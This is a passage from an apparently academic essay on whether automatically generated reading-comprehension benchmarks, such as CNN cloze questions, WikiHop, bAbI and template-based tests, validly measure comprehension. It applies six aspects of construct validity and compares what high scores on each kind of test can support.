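The first premise requires a principled body of content, but someone also has to choose the template. Dunietz and colleagues acknowledge that needs vary by application. Diddee and colleagues go further and argue that a benchmark's validity depends on who uses it. Their search tool therefore has no fixed definition of any ability, and users look for items that match their own definitions.

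The template includes causes because psychologists found that readers of stories keep track of them, whereas designers chose the rule "hide any name in a summary bullet" because software can find names. Both rules are explicit enough for others to criticise, so explicitness is not an advantage of the template.

People who disagree about the details can still agree on a core. Some lists for the passage about Ana and Tom might leave out that they are colleagues or that the office is in Lisbon, but it is hard to think of a sensible list that omits why Ana left or who has the key. A generator that can't ask about those facts fails by almost anyone's standard, so the objection weakens the case for one template much more than the case against the generators.

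Dunietz and colleagues expect legal and medical tools to need the same kinds of facts that readers of stories track. They give plausible examples, such as a program that compares somebody's account of a dispute with the law, but no evidence that a system with a high score on the template does better at such work.

Many of the concepts that benchmarks measure are, like reading comprehension, hard to define. Among the benchmark articles that defined what they measured, Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. They advise designers to state one definition and say which aspects it excludes. This doesn't prove that the definition is right, but it lets readers tell whether it fits their purpose.

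### Tests with modest names

A designer can also avoid this argument by claiming to measure something narrower than comprehension. MedHop would be open to little criticism if it were described only as a test of finding drug interactions across research abstracts. The CNN questions are a reasonable test of whether a system can identify which person or place a reworded statement is about. Dunietz and colleagues themselves say that current tests may be good enough for similar applications, such as a chatbot that looks up answers in product documentation.

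Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, though models may have seen some of them in training. They are less satisfied with the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

This defence works, but accepting it means accepting Dunietz and colleagues' conclusion that the score doesn't measure comprehension in general. It also depends on people using the modest name. The CNN questions appeared in a paper titled "Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend", and a leaderboard has little room to list what a test leaves out.

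Even a benchmark task with a modest name can cover less than the name suggests. According to Diddee and colleagues, a task called "Hindu Knowledge" covers the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of spiritual texts. They also compared it with items on Hinduism from another benchmark, in which models complete a text instead of choosing an answer. Some of the models that ranked highest on the first set ranked nearly last on the second. An accurate name therefore has to include the form of the questions as well as their subject.

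### Six kinds of evidence

Coverage belongs to the content aspect of construct validity, one of the six aspects that Sugawara and colleagues apply to reading tests. The other five determine which conclusions a score can support, even when everyone agrees on the content.

| Aspect | What it requires of a reading test | Example from generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items cover the skills of reading and represent them fairly | A CNN question can't have a cause as its answer |
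| Substantive | Correct answers come from the intended process | Systems could answer many WikiHop questions without the documents |
| Structural | The scores reflect the parts of the ability | Separate scores for names and prepositions revealed a weakness that an average would have hidden |
| Generalisability | Answer keys are reliable, and findings hold for other tests and systems | Only 45 of 100 WikiHop items clearly worked as intended |
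| External | Scores relate to other measures as one would expect | Rankings on the original bAbI tasks hardly matched those on SQuAD |
| Consequential | Using the score doesn't lead to harm or unfairness | A system chosen for its score might fail on misleading text or show social bias |

Sugawara and colleagues consider the substantive aspect the most important, because comprehension involves many steps that an observer can't see. Dunietz and colleagues start with content. The formula for the total score shows why a designer needs to consider both. Its lower limit, cs, is valid only if each correct answer reflects knowledge of the fact being tested. If 30 of the 95 points come from shortcuts, the lower limit in the first example falls from 19% to 13%. Removing every shortcut would still leave the range 80 points wide.

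The structural aspect is the easiest to improve. Most reading tests produce a single percentage, although HotpotQA also gives credit for identifying the sentences that support the answer. Sugawara and colleagues recommend a rubric, like the scoring guides that teachers use, that reports separate results for different skills and for the steps toward an answer. A rubric for a generated test could also list the kinds of content that the generator never covers and mark them as untested.

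The six aspects, together with the checks that researchers have made on each generator, suggest the following limits.

| Kind of test | What a high score can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every nth word deleted | The reader has a good command of the language, mostly within sentences | Substantive: most blanks don't require the rest of the passage |
| Names hidden in news | The reader can match a reworded statement to the right person or place | Content: only names can be answers |
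| Knowledge graph | The reader can combine linked facts, if people have checked the items and shortcuts don't work | Content, and often the answer key |
| Simulated world | The reader can keep track of people and things in simple text | Content and external: the worlds are small, and high scores may not carry over |
| Language model's questions | The reader can answer questions on whatever topics and skills the designers show that the test covers | Content: coverage is usually unknown |
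| Template | The reader knows where, when and why things happened in texts of this kind | External: nobody has yet linked the scores to practical uses |

Claims about questions written by language models need the most care, because these questions look like ones a person wrote but can rank models in a different order than human-written questions do, as happened with negation.

#### Combining several generators

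Designers could also combine generators that miss different propositions. For the passage about Ana and Tom, plain triples and a simulated world with bAbI's commands could together cover 10 of the 20 propositions. Adding blanks for deleted words raises this to 14, or 70%. A system that scored 95% on those 14 would score between 67% and 97% on the full 20, a much narrower range than any of the three generators could give alone.

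Two of the six missing propositions are that the heating failed before noon and that Ana wanted to get into the office. The other four are the pieces of general knowledge. A language model could write questions about all six if its prompt listed them. Averaging the scores of three existing tests would not show how much a system understood of any one text, because each test uses its own passages and none measures this by itself.
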